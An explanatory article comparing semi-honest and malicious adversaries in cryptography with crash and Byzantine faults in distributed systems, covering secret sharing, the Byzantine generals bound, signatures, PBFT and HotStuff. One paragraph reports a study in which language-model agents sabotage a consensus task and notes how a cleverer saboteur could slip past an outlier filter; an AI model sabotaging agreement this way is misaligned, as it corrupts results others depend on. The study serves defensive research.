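# Semi-honest versus malicious adversary models in cryptography and Byzantine fault tolerance

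## What the four adversary models assume

Cryptography and distributed computing both study groups of computers that have to produce a joint result even though some of them may be broken, compromised or dishonest. An adversary model is an assumption about how badly those computers can behave. Cryptographers mostly work with two models. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn private information, while a malicious adversary may do anything. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems similarly distinguish crash faults, where a machine stops, from Byzantine faults, where a machine behaves arbitrarily. A security proof covers only the behaviour that the model allows, but protection against a stronger adversary usually takes more machines, messages or computation, or comes with a weaker promise.

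### Protocols, parties and one adversary

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and a party is a participant in it. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines a protocol precisely by giving each party a "next-message" function. The function takes the party's private input, its random numbers and every message it has received so far. It returns either the next message and its destination, or an instruction to stop with some output. The function thus specifies what an honest party would send at every step, and "deviating from the protocol" has no clear meaning without such a specification.

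All the models treat the corrupted parties as if a single adversary controlled them. Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2009) call this the monolithic adversary in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction*. The assumption is useful even if real cheats would act separately, because coordinated cheating is the worst case for the honest parties, and a protocol that survives it also survives uncoordinated cheating. The standard definition also gives the adversary a corrupted party's whole history, including any data the protocol required that party to delete, because nobody else can check the deletion and an intruder can often recover the data anyway.

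The models differ in what the adversary can make a corrupted party do. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, puts the main types on one ladder, where each rung includes the powers of the rung before:

- Semi-honest (also passive, or honest-but-curious): the party follows the protocol exactly, but the adversary reads everything the party sees and tries to work out more than it should know.
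- Crash: the party may also stop, permanently, and possibly halfway through sending a round of messages.
- Omission: the adversary may drop any individual message that the party sends or receives. The party keeps running and does not know that anything is wrong.
- Byzantine, which cryptographers call malicious or active: the adversary controls the party completely.

So the four names describe three kinds of behaviour, with omission faults as an extra step between crashing and lying.

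Evans et al. give two reasons to take the semi-honest model seriously, even though reading one's own messages is barely an attack. First, designers often build protocols that resist stronger adversaries on top of semi-honest protocols. Second, the model fits some real threats. For instance, the members of a group may all behave today but be unable to guarantee that nobody will break into their stored records later.

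### Adding three salaries

Ana, Ben and Carla earn 62, 85 and 48 thousand dollars, and they want to know their combined pay without telling each other what they earn. (Boston University researchers built a tool for a real case like this, which let employers contribute payroll data to a study of pay gaps without showing it to anyone.) The three work modulo 1,000, adding or subtracting 1,000 until the result lies between 0 and 999.

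They use additive secret sharing. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the owner of a secret splits it into numbers called shares, giving every other party a random one and keeping the one that makes them all add up to the secret. Ana draws 880 for Ben and 765 for Carla, and keeps 417, because 417 + 880 + 765 = 2,062, which is 62 modulo 1,000. Ben and Carla do the same.

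| | Ana holds | Ben holds | Carla holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares of Ana's 62 | 417 | 880 | 765 |
| Shares of Ben's 85 | 233 | 509 | 343 |
| Shares of Carla's 48 | 951 | 126 | 971 |
| Sum, modulo 1,000 | 601 | 515 | 79 |

Each person adds up their own column, which takes no communication, and announces the result. The three results add up to 1,195, so the total is 195.

Suppose Carla is semi-honest. She has seen one share from Ana, one from Ben and the two announcements. By subtracting the shares she handed out, she can work out that Ana and Ben together earn 147, but she could have got that from the total and her own salary. She cannot work out how much of the 147 each of them earns. If Ana earned 100 and Ben 47, Ana could have kept 455 instead of 417, and Ben could have sent her 195 instead of 233, and Carla would have seen the same numbers. The same kind of adjustment works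 for any other split, so every split fits what she saw equally well.

If Ben and Carla pool what they know, they can learn Ana's salary by subtracting their own salaries from the total. No protocol that reveals the total to them can prevent this.

Now suppose Carla is malicious and announces last. She has heard 601 and 515, which add up to 116 modulo 1,000, and she wants the total to be 900, so she announces 784. Ana and Ben compute 900 and can't tell that she lied, because 784 looks just as random as her true value, 79, would have. Carla can still compute the correct total because she knows the true value. She can produce any total T by announcing T − 116 modulo 1,000.

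Asking everyone to announce at the same moment does not help much, because cryptographers normally assume a "rushing" adversary, which sees the honest parties' messages in each round before choosing its own. Cramer and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a corrupted party can pretend its connection is hanging until the other messages arrive. In the non-rushing model, which Abraham also defines, Carla would have to fix her number before hearing the others. She could then shift the total by an amount of her choice, but she could not choose the total.

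The weaker faults also do damage here. If Carla's machine crashes before it announces anything, Ana and Ben are left with 601 and 515, from which they can learn nothing about the total. If it crashes between two messages, or silently drops one of them, Ana may get the total while Ben does not. A Byzantine Carla can do more damage by announcing 784 to Ana and 79 to Ben, so that they get different totals with no sign that anything is wrong. Telling different recipients different things in the same step is called equivocation.

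### The ideal world and the real one

Defining "secure" for a protocol like this with a list of requirements is difficult because it is hard to know when the list is complete. For example, a sealed-bid auction could keep every bid secret and count every bid correctly but still be insecure. Cramer and colleagues point out that a cheat might be able to alter a rival's encrypted bid to make it one euro higher, and submit the result as their own without learning the amount.

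The standard definition compares the real world, where the parties have only the protocol, with an ideal world that has an incorruptible trusted party, called the ideal functionality. Everyone privately sends the trusted party an input, and it computes the agreed function and returns the outputs. In the salary case, it would receive three numbers and return their sum. The protocol is secure if an adversary attacking it can achieve nothing that an adversary corrupting the same parties in the ideal world could not.

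The proof method is simulation. For a semi-honest adversary, let C be the set of corrupted parties, and let party i have input xᵢ and output yᵢ. In the ideal world, the adversary learns only xᵢ and yᵢ for each i in C. In the real world, it also sees those parties' random numbers and the messages they received. The proof must supply a simulator, an efficient program that takes only the corrupted parties' inputs and outputs and produces a fake record of what the adversary sees, with the same distribution as the real one. If such a simulator exists, the adversary learns nothing from the real record that it could not have computed from those inputs and outputs.

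For a semi-honest Carla the simulator is short:

1. Take her salary, 48, and the total, 195.
2. Draw her random numbers, and draw two more to play the shares from Ana and Ben. This fixes her column sum.
3. Draw a random number to play Ana's announcement.
4. Set Ben's announcement to whatever makes the three sums come to 195.

Real runs produce exactly this distribution, so the security is perfect. Weaker definitions allow a tiny statistical difference, or one that no efficient program can detect.

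Malicious adversaries complicate the security definition in two ways. They can make the honest parties' outputs wrong, so the comparison has to cover those outputs as well as what the adversary sees. A malicious party also has no well-defined input, since it may ignore the one it was given. The simulator therefore has to find an "effective input" that it could give the trusted party to explain the cheating. Evans and his co-authors call this step extraction.

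The salary protocol does not meet this definition. Carla's 784 has the same effect as a salary of 753, since 753 + 147 = 900. She can lie about her salary even in the ideal world, because the trusted party cannot know what she earns. But there she must name a salary before she learns anything about the other two, and no number fixed in advance brings the total to 900 for every possible pair. So no simulator can exist for an adversary who always forces the total to 900, and the definition rules out the protocol even if nobody anticipated this attack.

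### The guarantees

The list of requirements still usefully describes what the ideal world provides. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) lists five central guarantees. A malicious Carla who sends her message last breaks four of them.

| Guarantee | Meaning | With a malicious Carla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Nobody learns more than their own output reveals | Holds |
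| Correctness | Honest parties never accept a wrong output | Fails: Ana and Ben accept 900 |
| Independence of inputs | Corrupted parties choose inputs without knowledge of the honest ones | Fails: she picks her effective 753 after learning the 147 |
| Fairness | If any party gets the output, all do | Fails: she can hear the others and say nothing |
| Guaranteed output delivery | Honest parties always get the output | Fails for the same reason |

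Guaranteed output delivery implies fairness, but a protocol can be fair even if no party receives an output. Against a semi-honest adversary, only privacy is difficult to achieve. The other four properties hold because all parties are assumed to follow the protocol, provided the protocol computes the right function.

Lindell and Pinkas note that no general protocol can provide fairness or guaranteed output delivery once half or more of the parties may be corrupted, which includes every two-party protocol with one corrupted party. The usual response is to weaken the ideal world to allow "security with abort". The trusted party computes the outputs and gives the adversary its share first. The adversary then says "continue" or "abort", and the honest parties receive either their outputs or a notice that the run has failed. In the two-party version, a corrupted party can only refuse to take part,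 substitute a different input or quit early.

### What else a model has to fix

Besides the adversary's behaviour, a full model specifies how many of the n parties the adversary may corrupt. This number is written t, and there is an honest majority when t is below n/2 and a dishonest majority otherwise. *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) is organised around this split because the techniques on the two sides tend to be very different. A model must also specify how much computing the adversary can do and when corruption happens, which may be before the protocol starts or during it in response to what the adversary sees. These choices can be combined freely. Some behaviours also fall between semi-honest and malicious, such as that of the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught.

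The models also make assumptions about the network, which can be synchronous, meaning every message arrives within a known time limit Δ, or asynchronous, meaning every message arrives eventually but the delay has no limit. Assuming an asynchronous network is safer but much harder to work with, because a party cannot tell whether a message is slow or was never sent. If Ana has heard nothing from Carla, she does not know whether to give up or keep waiting. No deterministic protocol can guarantee that machines on an asynchronous network reach a common decision if even one of them might crash.

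Choosing Δ is also difficult. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, gives ten minutes and a tenth of a second as example limits. Messages will probably arrive within ten minutes, but a limit that long can leave everyone waiting through very long timeouts. Delays on a real network will sometimes exceed a tenth of a second, and a protocol whose correctness depends on that limit may then give wrong results.

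In 1988, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* introduced partial synchrony as a compromise. Message delays may exceed the limit Δ by any amount until some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time (GST), and stay within it from then on. In the simplest version, a message sent at time x arrives by Δ + max(x, GST). In another version, the limit always holds but its value is unknown. Designers usually aim for protocols that never produce conflicting decisions, however late the messages are, but that are guaranteed to finish only once the network has stabilized.

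### Secrets in one field, agreement in the other

Dwork and colleagues also rank faults by how destructive they are, starting with machines that stop, but their list has no semi-honest category. They study consensus, in which each machine starts with a value and all the correct machines must eventually decide on the same one. If the correct machines all started with the same value, they must choose it. Consensus doesn't require keeping anything secret, so a machine that follows the protocol while reading everything that passes through it counts as correct.

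Classical fault tolerance protects agreement and availability, while cryptography protects secrets and the correctness of the result. The two fields have nearly opposite priorities when a machine goes silent. Much of the reason for replicating a database is to keep it running when that happens. Most protocols for secure multiparty computation, in which parties compute a joint function of their private inputs, provide only security with abort. De Viti and colleagues note that an adversary can therefore block these protocols by forcing repeated aborts.

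Cryptographers still need agreement, because many of their protocols require a party to broadcast a message to everyone. If Carla is malicious, she can equivocate by sending Ana and Ben different messages, and they may not be able to tell. Cramer and colleagues therefore either assume a channel that delivers the same message to every honest party or build one out of ordinary messages, which requires solving what distributed-systems researchers call the Byzantine generals problem.

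## The Byzantine generals and the cost of lying machines

In the late 1970s SRI International was developing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control. Its processors had to agree on clock times, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) recall in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that the designers at first "naively assumed" simple majority votes would be enough. But a vote only works if every working processor counts the same votes, and a faulty processor can prevent that by sending different values to different processors. In a later note on the paper, Lamport writes that people had generally, and mistakenly, believed a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

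### One commander, one order

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate only by messenger, some of them are traitors, and the loyal ones must all attack or all retreat. The loyal generals should also avoid adopting a bad plan, but the paper doesn't try to define what makes a plan bad. Instead, every general announces an opinion and the majority wins. A few traitors can then change the outcome only when the vote is close, in which case neither choice was clearly bad.

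For this to work, all the loyal generals need the same list of opinions, so it's enough to solve the problem for one opinion at a time. A commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

This is the broadcast that cryptographers need. The loyal lieutenants don't have to work out who the traitors are, and if the commander is a traitor, they may obey any order as long as they all obey the same one.

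The basic version uses "oral" messages. They arrive intact, and the receiver knows who sent them and can tell when one is missing. Detecting a missing message requires a synchronous network. The receiver can't prove to anyone else what he was told.

### Why three generals are not enough

Suppose there are three generals and one traitor. The commander sends his order, and each lieutenant tells the other what he received. Consider three cases:

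| Case | Traitor | Commander's order to 1 | Commander's order to 2 | Lieutenant 1 reports | Lieutenant 2 reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | attack | retreat |
| B | Commander | attack | retreat | attack | retreat |
| C | Lieutenant 1 | retreat | retreat | attack | retreat |

Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in cases A and B: "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. In case A the commander is loyal, so IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. He must therefore attack in case B too. Lieutenant 2 can't tell case B from case C, where IC2 requires him to retreat, so he retreats in case B. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently in case B, which violates IC1.

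Lamport and his co-authors warn readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, having seen equally plausible proofs of false results. Pease and colleagues had already proved rigorously that no number of message rounds would help. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt later found a shorter proof, which Roughgarden (2021) explains in *Foundations of Blockchains*.

Assume that some protocol does work for three generals and one traitor. Install it on six machines and connect them in a ring, in this order: a commander with the order "attack", a Lieutenant 1, a Lieutenant 2, a commander with the order "retreat", another Lieutenant 1 and another Lieutenant 2, who sits next to the first commander. Each machine has one neighbour in each of the other two roles, so it can't tell that this isn't an ordinary run with three generals. Nobody designed the protocol for a ring, but nothing stops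 anyone from running it there, and three pairs of neighbours constrain the result:

- The "attack" commander and the Lieutenant 1 beside him see what they would see if a traitorous Lieutenant 2 were simulating the other four machines. By IC2, this Lieutenant 1 attacks.
- The "retreat" commander and the Lieutenant 2 listed just before him see what they would see if a traitorous Lieutenant 1 were simulating the other four. By IC2, this Lieutenant 2 retreats.
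- These two lieutenants are also neighbours, and they see what they would see if a traitorous commander were simulating the other four. By IC1, they do the same thing.

The three can't all be true, so no such protocol exists. Roughgarden's version covers protocols that don't use randomness, but he notes that adding randomness doesn't really get around the impossibility.

Larger groups reduce to this case. Suppose a protocol let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could then play two parts each, and one traitor among them would control only two parts. That would give them a working three-general protocol, which is impossible. The same argument applies to n generals and f traitors whenever n ≤ 3f, because three generals can divide the n parts so that nobody plays more than f. Withstanding f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues prove the same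 bound for approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Four generals, message by message

The problem is solvable with 3f + 1 generals. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport credits Shostak with the algorithm for four processors and Pease with the general one. The 1982 paper gives a simpler version, OM(f), short for "oral messages". In OM(0), the commander sends his order and the lieutenants obey it, treating silence as "retreat". In OM(f), each lieutenant also passes on the order he received, acting as the commander in a run of OM(f − 1) among the lieutenants. He then obeys the majority of the orders he has heard.

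With four generals and one traitor, this takes nine messages, three from the commander and six between the lieutenants. In the first run below, the commander orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 falsely tells the other two lieutenants that the order was to retreat. In the second, the commander is the traitor and sends one order to Lieutenant 2 and a different one to the other two lieutenants.

| Run | Receiver | From commander | From Lt 1 | From Lt 2 | From Lt 3 | Majority |
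| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenant 3 lies | Lt 1 | attack | – | attack | retreat | attack |
| | Lt 2 | attack | attack | – | retreat | attack |
| Commander lies | Lt 1 | attack | – | retreat | attack | attack |
| | Lt 2 | retreat | attack | – | attack | attack |
| | Lt 3 | attack | attack | retreat | – | attack |

In the first run, the fourth general supplies the vote that a lieutenant in a group of three lacks. In the second, the commander is the only traitor, so the lieutenants all pass on his orders faithfully. They end up with the same three values, whatever those values are, and Lieutenant 2 attacks even though the commander told him to retreat.

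The general proof repeats this reasoning. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are, and there are still more than 3(f − 1) lieutenants. OM(f − 1) therefore works for every value the lieutenants pass on, so the loyal ones take a majority over identical lists.

The algorithm needs f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows very quickly. The last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages, which is 120 for seven generals with two traitors and 3,024 for ten with three. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, reduced the number of messages to at most the order of n⁵, but their algorithm runs for 4f + 4 rounds.

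### What signatures change

Three generals can handle one traitor if they sign their messages, provided that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and everybody can check it. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange the signed orders, see that he equivocated, and retreat under the same default rule. If a lieutenant is the traitor, he can withhold the commander's order but can't forge a different one. The ring argument also fails, because the traitor would need a loyal general's key to simulate the other machines.

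A Decentralized Thoughts (2019) post explains why forwarding signed orders is not enough alone. Suppose the protocol has two rounds and the traitorous commander sends nothing in the first. In the second, he sends a signed "attack" order to Lieutenant 1 only. Lieutenant 1 attacks but has no time to tell Lieutenant 2, who retreats.

Dolev and Strong's protocol prevents this by requiring more signatures on later messages:

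1. In round 1 the commander signs his order and sends it to everyone.
2. A lieutenant accepts an order that arrives in round k only if k different generals have signed it, starting with the commander. He adds his own signature and sends it to everyone in the next round. He does this for at most two different orders, since two are enough to expose the commander.
3. After round f + 1, a lieutenant who has accepted exactly one order obeys it. Otherwise he retreats.

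If a loyal lieutenant accepts an order before the last round, he still has time to forward it. If he accepts one in the last round, round f + 1, it carries f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from a loyal general who has already sent the order to everyone.

For example, suppose the commander and Lieutenant 3 are both traitors in a group of four, so that f = 2 and there are three rounds. Together they can produce an order with two signatures. Lieutenant 1 rejects the order if it reaches him in round 3, because it has too few signatures. If it reaches him in round 2, he accepts it, adds a third signature and passes it to Lieutenant 2. Without signatures, tolerating two traitors would require seven generals.

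This works for any number of traitors and takes on the order of n² messages. Dolev and Strong also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer (if n > f + 1), even if the faulty machines' only fault is failing to relay messages. Their proof changes one run of the protocol into another one message at a time, so that at each step the two runs look identical to some correct machine, which must therefore decide as before. With only f rounds, such steps connect runs in which the sender starts with different values, so the decision could not depend on the sender's value.

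The f + 1 bound applies to the worst case, and randomised protocols can take fewer rounds on average. Katz and Koo showed that with signatures and an honest majority, the expected number of rounds needed for agreement doesn't grow with n. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* later gave a protocol that takes 10 rounds on average if the adversary chooses in advance whom to corrupt, which is fewer than f + 1 only when f is at least 10.

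Signatures require everyone to know in advance which public key belongs to whom. A traitor can also replay an old signed order, so Lamport and colleagues attach a sequence number to each value. Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin prove in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* that without a label of this kind for each run, a deterministic protocol with r rounds stays secure for at most 2r − 1 runs in a row when a third or more of the parties may be corrupt.

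How strong the signatures have to be depends on why machines fail. For random malfunctions, Lamport and his co-authors suggest signing a message by multiplying it by a secret odd number, modulo a power of two. A broken processor is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by accident. A malicious one could work out the secret from the number used to check signatures, so stopping it requires a cryptographically secure signature scheme.

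### How many machines each kind of fault requires

The 3f + 1 bound assumed a synchronous network without signatures. The table gives the smallest n for other combinations. It draws on the results of Dwork and colleagues and a summary by Decentralized Thoughts (2021).

| Network | Crash faults | Byzantine, with signatures | Byzantine, without signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous | f + 1 | f + 1 for broadcast; 2f + 1 for consensus or a replicated service | 3f + 1 |
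| Partially synchronous | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Asynchronous, deterministic | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Asynchronous, randomised | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

One entry has two numbers because broadcast can tolerate more faulty machines than consensus. In broadcast there is one sender, whose signature shows which values are genuine. In consensus every machine starts with its own value. If half the machines are faulty, they can follow the protocol perfectly as if they had started with a different value from the correct half, and signatures can't show which half is faulty. A replicated service has a further difficulty because its clients may be offline while the servers run the protocol. Dolev and Strong's rule depends on when a message arrived, and a server can't prove that to a client afterwards.

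Tolerating crash faults takes more machines under partial synchrony because a slow machine looks like a crashed one. To show that 2f machines cannot tolerate f crashes, Dwork and colleagues split them into two halves, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, and delay all messages between the halves. Each half must allow for the other having crashed, so it eventually decides on its own value, and the two decisions conflict. With 2f + 1 machines, any two groups of f + 1 share at least one member, and practical protocols use this overlap to prevent conflicting decisions.

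For Byzantine faults, the argument divides 3f machines into three groups, P, Q and R. P starts with 0 and R with 1, and the network delays messages between them. The machines in Q are faulty. They behave towards P as if they had started with 0 and R had crashed, and towards R as if they had started with 1 and P had crashed. So P decides 0 and R decides 1. Signatures don't help, because the machines in Q can sign both sets of messages with their own keys, and P and R can't compare them until after they have decided.

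The often-quoted summary "2f + 1 for crashes, 3f + 1 for Byzantine faults" is right for partial synchrony, which most practical systems assume. Ko's lecture slides *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, for instance, give both numbers without a timing assumption. On a synchronous network without signatures, tolerating Byzantine faults takes 2f more machines than tolerating crashes. With signatures, synchronous broadcast needs no more machines for Byzantine faults than for crashes.

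### Some adversary wins, but not every adversary

The impossibility proof means that when n ≤ 3f, every protocol without signatures has some adversary that can defeat it, though many other adversaries will fail. In the three-general example, a traitorous Lieutenant 2 does no harm if he reports the order truthfully, and if he disappears, Lieutenant 1 can obey the commander. Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* make the same point about asynchronous networks, where no algorithm tolerates every possible single crash but an algorithm may well tolerate a particular one.

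*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested language-model agents that tried to agree on a number while others sabotaged them. The honest agents ignored the most extreme proposals, and they still agreed almost every time, even when there were too many saboteurs for the theorem to guarantee agreement. The saboteurs had proposed extreme values, which this filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer adversary could have proposed values within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

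Having enough machines doesn't ensure agreement either, since the theorem guarantees only that a correct algorithm exists. Without the filter, the same agents often failed to agree even when n was well above 3f + 1.

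## Replicated servers that tolerate crashes or lies

The Byzantine generals have to agree on a single command, but a database or file server handles a continuous stream of requests. Its operators keep several copies, called replicas, so that the service survives when a machine fails. The usual technique is state machine replication. If the service is deterministic, replicas that start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order stay identical. This requires the replicas to agree on the order of the requests.

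### Quorums that overlap

A replica can't wait for replies from all n replicas before it acts, because f of them may never answer. It waits instead for a quorum of q replicas, where q is at most n − f. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n replicas, so if 2q > n, the quorum that makes a later decision includes at least one replica that took part in the earlier one.

If replicas can only crash, two quorums need to share only one replica, because it will correctly report what it has stored. With q = n − f, the condition 2q − n ≥ 1 becomes n ≥ 2f + 1, and a quorum is f + 1. If replicas can lie, up to f of the shared ones may do so, so two quorums must share at least f + 1. The condition 2q − n ≥ f + 1 becomes n ≥ 3f + 1, and a quorum is 2f + 1. As zkSecurity's *Optimistic One-Vote-Round Finality in BFT Consensus* explains, a quorum must be large enough that any two share an honest replica, but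 small enough for the honest replicas to form one on their own.

| Faults (f) | Crash: replicas | Quorum | Overlap | Byzantine: replicas | Quorum | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

In Raft, a widely used simplification of Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol, much depends on the shared replica's honesty. A Raft leader numbers each request, sends it to the other replicas, and confirms it to the client once a majority, including the leader, has stored it. Suppose replica A leads a group of three, stores a bank transfer together with B, confirms it, and then loses its network connection for a few seconds. C stops hearing from A and asks for B's vote to become the new leader. B refuses because Raft forbids a replica to vote for a candidate whose records are less up to date than its own.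 B then becomes leader with C's vote, and the transfer is preserved.

If B is malicious, it can vote for C anyway. C then becomes leader without any record of the transfer, and when A reconnects, it has to replace its own records with C's. One malicious replica can therefore erase a transaction that the service had already confirmed.

With four replicas and quorums of three, any later quorum would include at least two replicas that had recorded the transfer, and at most one of them could report it falsely. The new leader still has to determine which report to trust, so the honest replica must supply evidence along with its record.

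### How PBFT handles a request

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, now called PBFT, that provides this evidence. PBFT extends Viewstamped Replication, a crash-tolerant protocol that the same MIT group developed in the 1980s, as Liskov recounts in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Earlier Byzantine-tolerant systems that aimed to be practical relied on known limits on message delays. An attacker could slow down honest replicas, which is usually easier than breaking into them, until the others took them for faulty and expelled them. PBFT uses timeouts only to keep the service moving, so late messages can delay an answer but can't make it wrong.

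One replica, the primary, proposes the order of requests, and the others are backups. A period with the same primary is called a view. With four replicas and f = 1, a request goes through five steps:

1. Request: The client signs a request, adds a timestamp and sends it to the primary.
2. Pre-prepare: The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends the backups a signed message containing the number, the view and a digest (a short fingerprint of the request).
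3. Prepare: Each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other replicas. A replica is "prepared" once it has the proposal and 2f matching prepare messages from different backups. With f = 1, this means that three replicas support the same number for the same request.
4. Commit: Each prepared replica tells all the others that it is prepared. A replica that has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, which may include its own, executes the request as soon as it has executed all the lower-numbered ones.
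5. Reply: Every replica sends its result directly to the client, who accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent the same one.

Each kind of lie meets a different check:

| Lie | What stops it |
| --- | --- |
| The primary invents a request or replays an old one | The client's signature and timestamp |
| The primary gives two requests the same number | The prepare step |
| The primary jumps to a huge number to use up the supply | Backups reject numbers outside a set range |
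| The primary ignores a client | The client contacts every replica, and the backups replace the primary if it still does nothing |
| A new primary drops a request that somebody has already executed | The commit step |
| A replica sends the client a false result | The client's wait for f + 1 matching replies |

The prepare step deals with equivocation. Suppose the primary, replica 0, proposes payment X as number 7 to replicas 1 and 2, and payment Y as number 7 to replica 3. Replicas 1 and 2 exchange matching prepare messages and become prepared for X. Replica 3 needs one more prepare message for Y, but replicas 1 and 2 won't send it because an honest backup never accepts two requests for the same number in the same view. If the primary instead sends each backup a different payment, nobody becomes prepared, and the backups eventually time out and replace the primary.

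The commit step is necessary because the prepare step prevents two requests from being prepared under the same number only within one view, and a change of primary starts a new view. Suppose replicas executed a request as soon as they were prepared, and replica 3 is faulty and silent. Replica 1 receives the proposal to give X number 7 and replica 2's prepare message, so it executes X. Its own prepare message gets lost, which leaves replicas 0 and 2 one message short. If replica 1 then loses its connection, the other three can move to a new view in which nobody reports that X was prepared. The new primary then gives number 7 to Y, and the other working replicas execute Y where replica 1 executed X.

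The commit step requires replica 1 to confirm that three replicas are prepared before it executes X. At least two of them are honest, so any three replicas that start a new view include at least one honest replica that was prepared for X. That replica can prove this with the signed messages it collected. The new primary has to pass on the reports it received, so the backups can check that it hasn't left X out.

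Clients can misbehave too. PBFT ensures that every honest replica processes a faulty client's requests in the same order, but a client with permission to edit a file can still fill it with garbage. PBFT also doesn't stop a semi-honest replica from reading the data. Castro and Liskov explain that replicas generally need readable data to execute operations efficiently, though secret sharing could hide the parts that the service only stores. Adding a fourth replica slightly weakens confidentiality, because an attacker has one more machine to break into.

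### Counting messages and measuring time

To handle one request, PBFT with four replicas uses 29 messages, made up of the client's request, 3 pre-prepare messages, 9 prepare messages, 12 commit messages and 4 replies. Raft with three replicas uses 6, made up of the request, two messages from the leader, two acknowledgements and one reply. Raft's leader can tell the other replicas that an entry has committed in its next routine message. With n replicas, PBFT's traffic between them grows as 2n(n − 1), because replicas send messages to all the others in both the prepare and commit steps.

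Castro and Liskov found that a file service built on PBFT was only 3% slower than Digital Unix's own server for NFS, a standard protocol for sharing files over a network. They ran four replicas on an isolated network and used the Andrew benchmark, which imitates a programmer copying, inspecting and compiling source code. The replicas authenticated ordinary messages with shared-key codes instead of public-key signatures, which are slower to compute.

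The 3% figure understates how much replication slows the service. The Digital Unix server ran on one machine without replication, but it often had to write changes to disk before it could reply. The replicated service skipped this wait because several machines already held the change. When Castro and Liskov compared it with an unreplicated version of their own code, which also skipped the wait, the replicated version took 26% longer. Both figures are also lower because the client spends much of the benchmark computing rather than waiting for the server. For an operation that does nothing, replication more than tripled the response time compared with a single server using the same kind of authentication.

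All these runs were free of faults, and none compared PBFT with a crash-tolerant replicated service. They show that Byzantine-tolerant replication could be fast enough to use, but not how much overhead it adds compared with crash-tolerant replication. The speed result was still important. Platania and colleagues (2016) credit PBFT as the first protocol to show that Byzantine fault tolerance could be practical and perform well.

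The quadratic growth in messages matters more in large groups. HotStuff, which Yin, Malkhi and colleagues published in 2019, avoids it by having replicas send their votes only to the leader. The leader combines 2f + 1 votes into one short certificate using a threshold signature, which only a large enough group of signers can produce, and sends the certificate to everyone. Anyone can check the certificate, so the replicas don't need to send their votes to one another.

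The table shows how many messages replicas exchange to reach one decision. The HotStuff figure is for the basic version, in which the leader hears from the other replicas, broadcasts four times and collects votes three times.

| Protocol | Messages | f = 1 | f = 33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raft, n = 2f + 1 | 2(n − 1) | 4 | 132 |
| PBFT, n = 3f + 1 | 2n(n − 1) | 24 | 19,800 |
| HotStuff, n = 3f + 1 | 8(n − 1) | 24 | 792 |

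The saving is even larger when the leader fails. A new PBFT primary must forward long bundles of signed evidence to everyone, while a new HotStuff leader sends a single certificate. In exchange, HotStuff needs one more round of voting than PBFT. A new leader receives messages from only 2f + 1 replicas, so it might miss the only honest replica locked on an earlier proposal, which will reject any conflicting one. The extra round ensures that at least f + 1 honest replicas have the certificate for a proposal before any honest replica locks on it, so the new leader will receive a message from at least one of them. HotStuff therefore suits large groups better than small ones, where the extra round adds delay and there are few messages to save.

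### Paying for only part of the protection

The 3f + 1 bound covers the case where every faulty replica may lie, nothing limits what the lying replicas can sign, and the network may delay honest replicas' messages at the worst moment. Dropping one of these assumptions can reduce the number of replicas the service needs.

UpRight, which Clement and colleagues presented in 2009, keeps a service available with up to u faulty replicas, of which up to r may lie. A quorum is n − u of the n replicas, so any two quorums share at least n − 2u. This overlap must contain at least r + 1 replicas to guarantee an honest one, so the service needs n = 2u + r + 1. Setting r = 0 gives the crash-tolerant 2u + 1, and setting r = u gives the Byzantine 3u + 1. Tolerating two faults takes five replicas if neither can be a lie, six if one can, and seven if both can.

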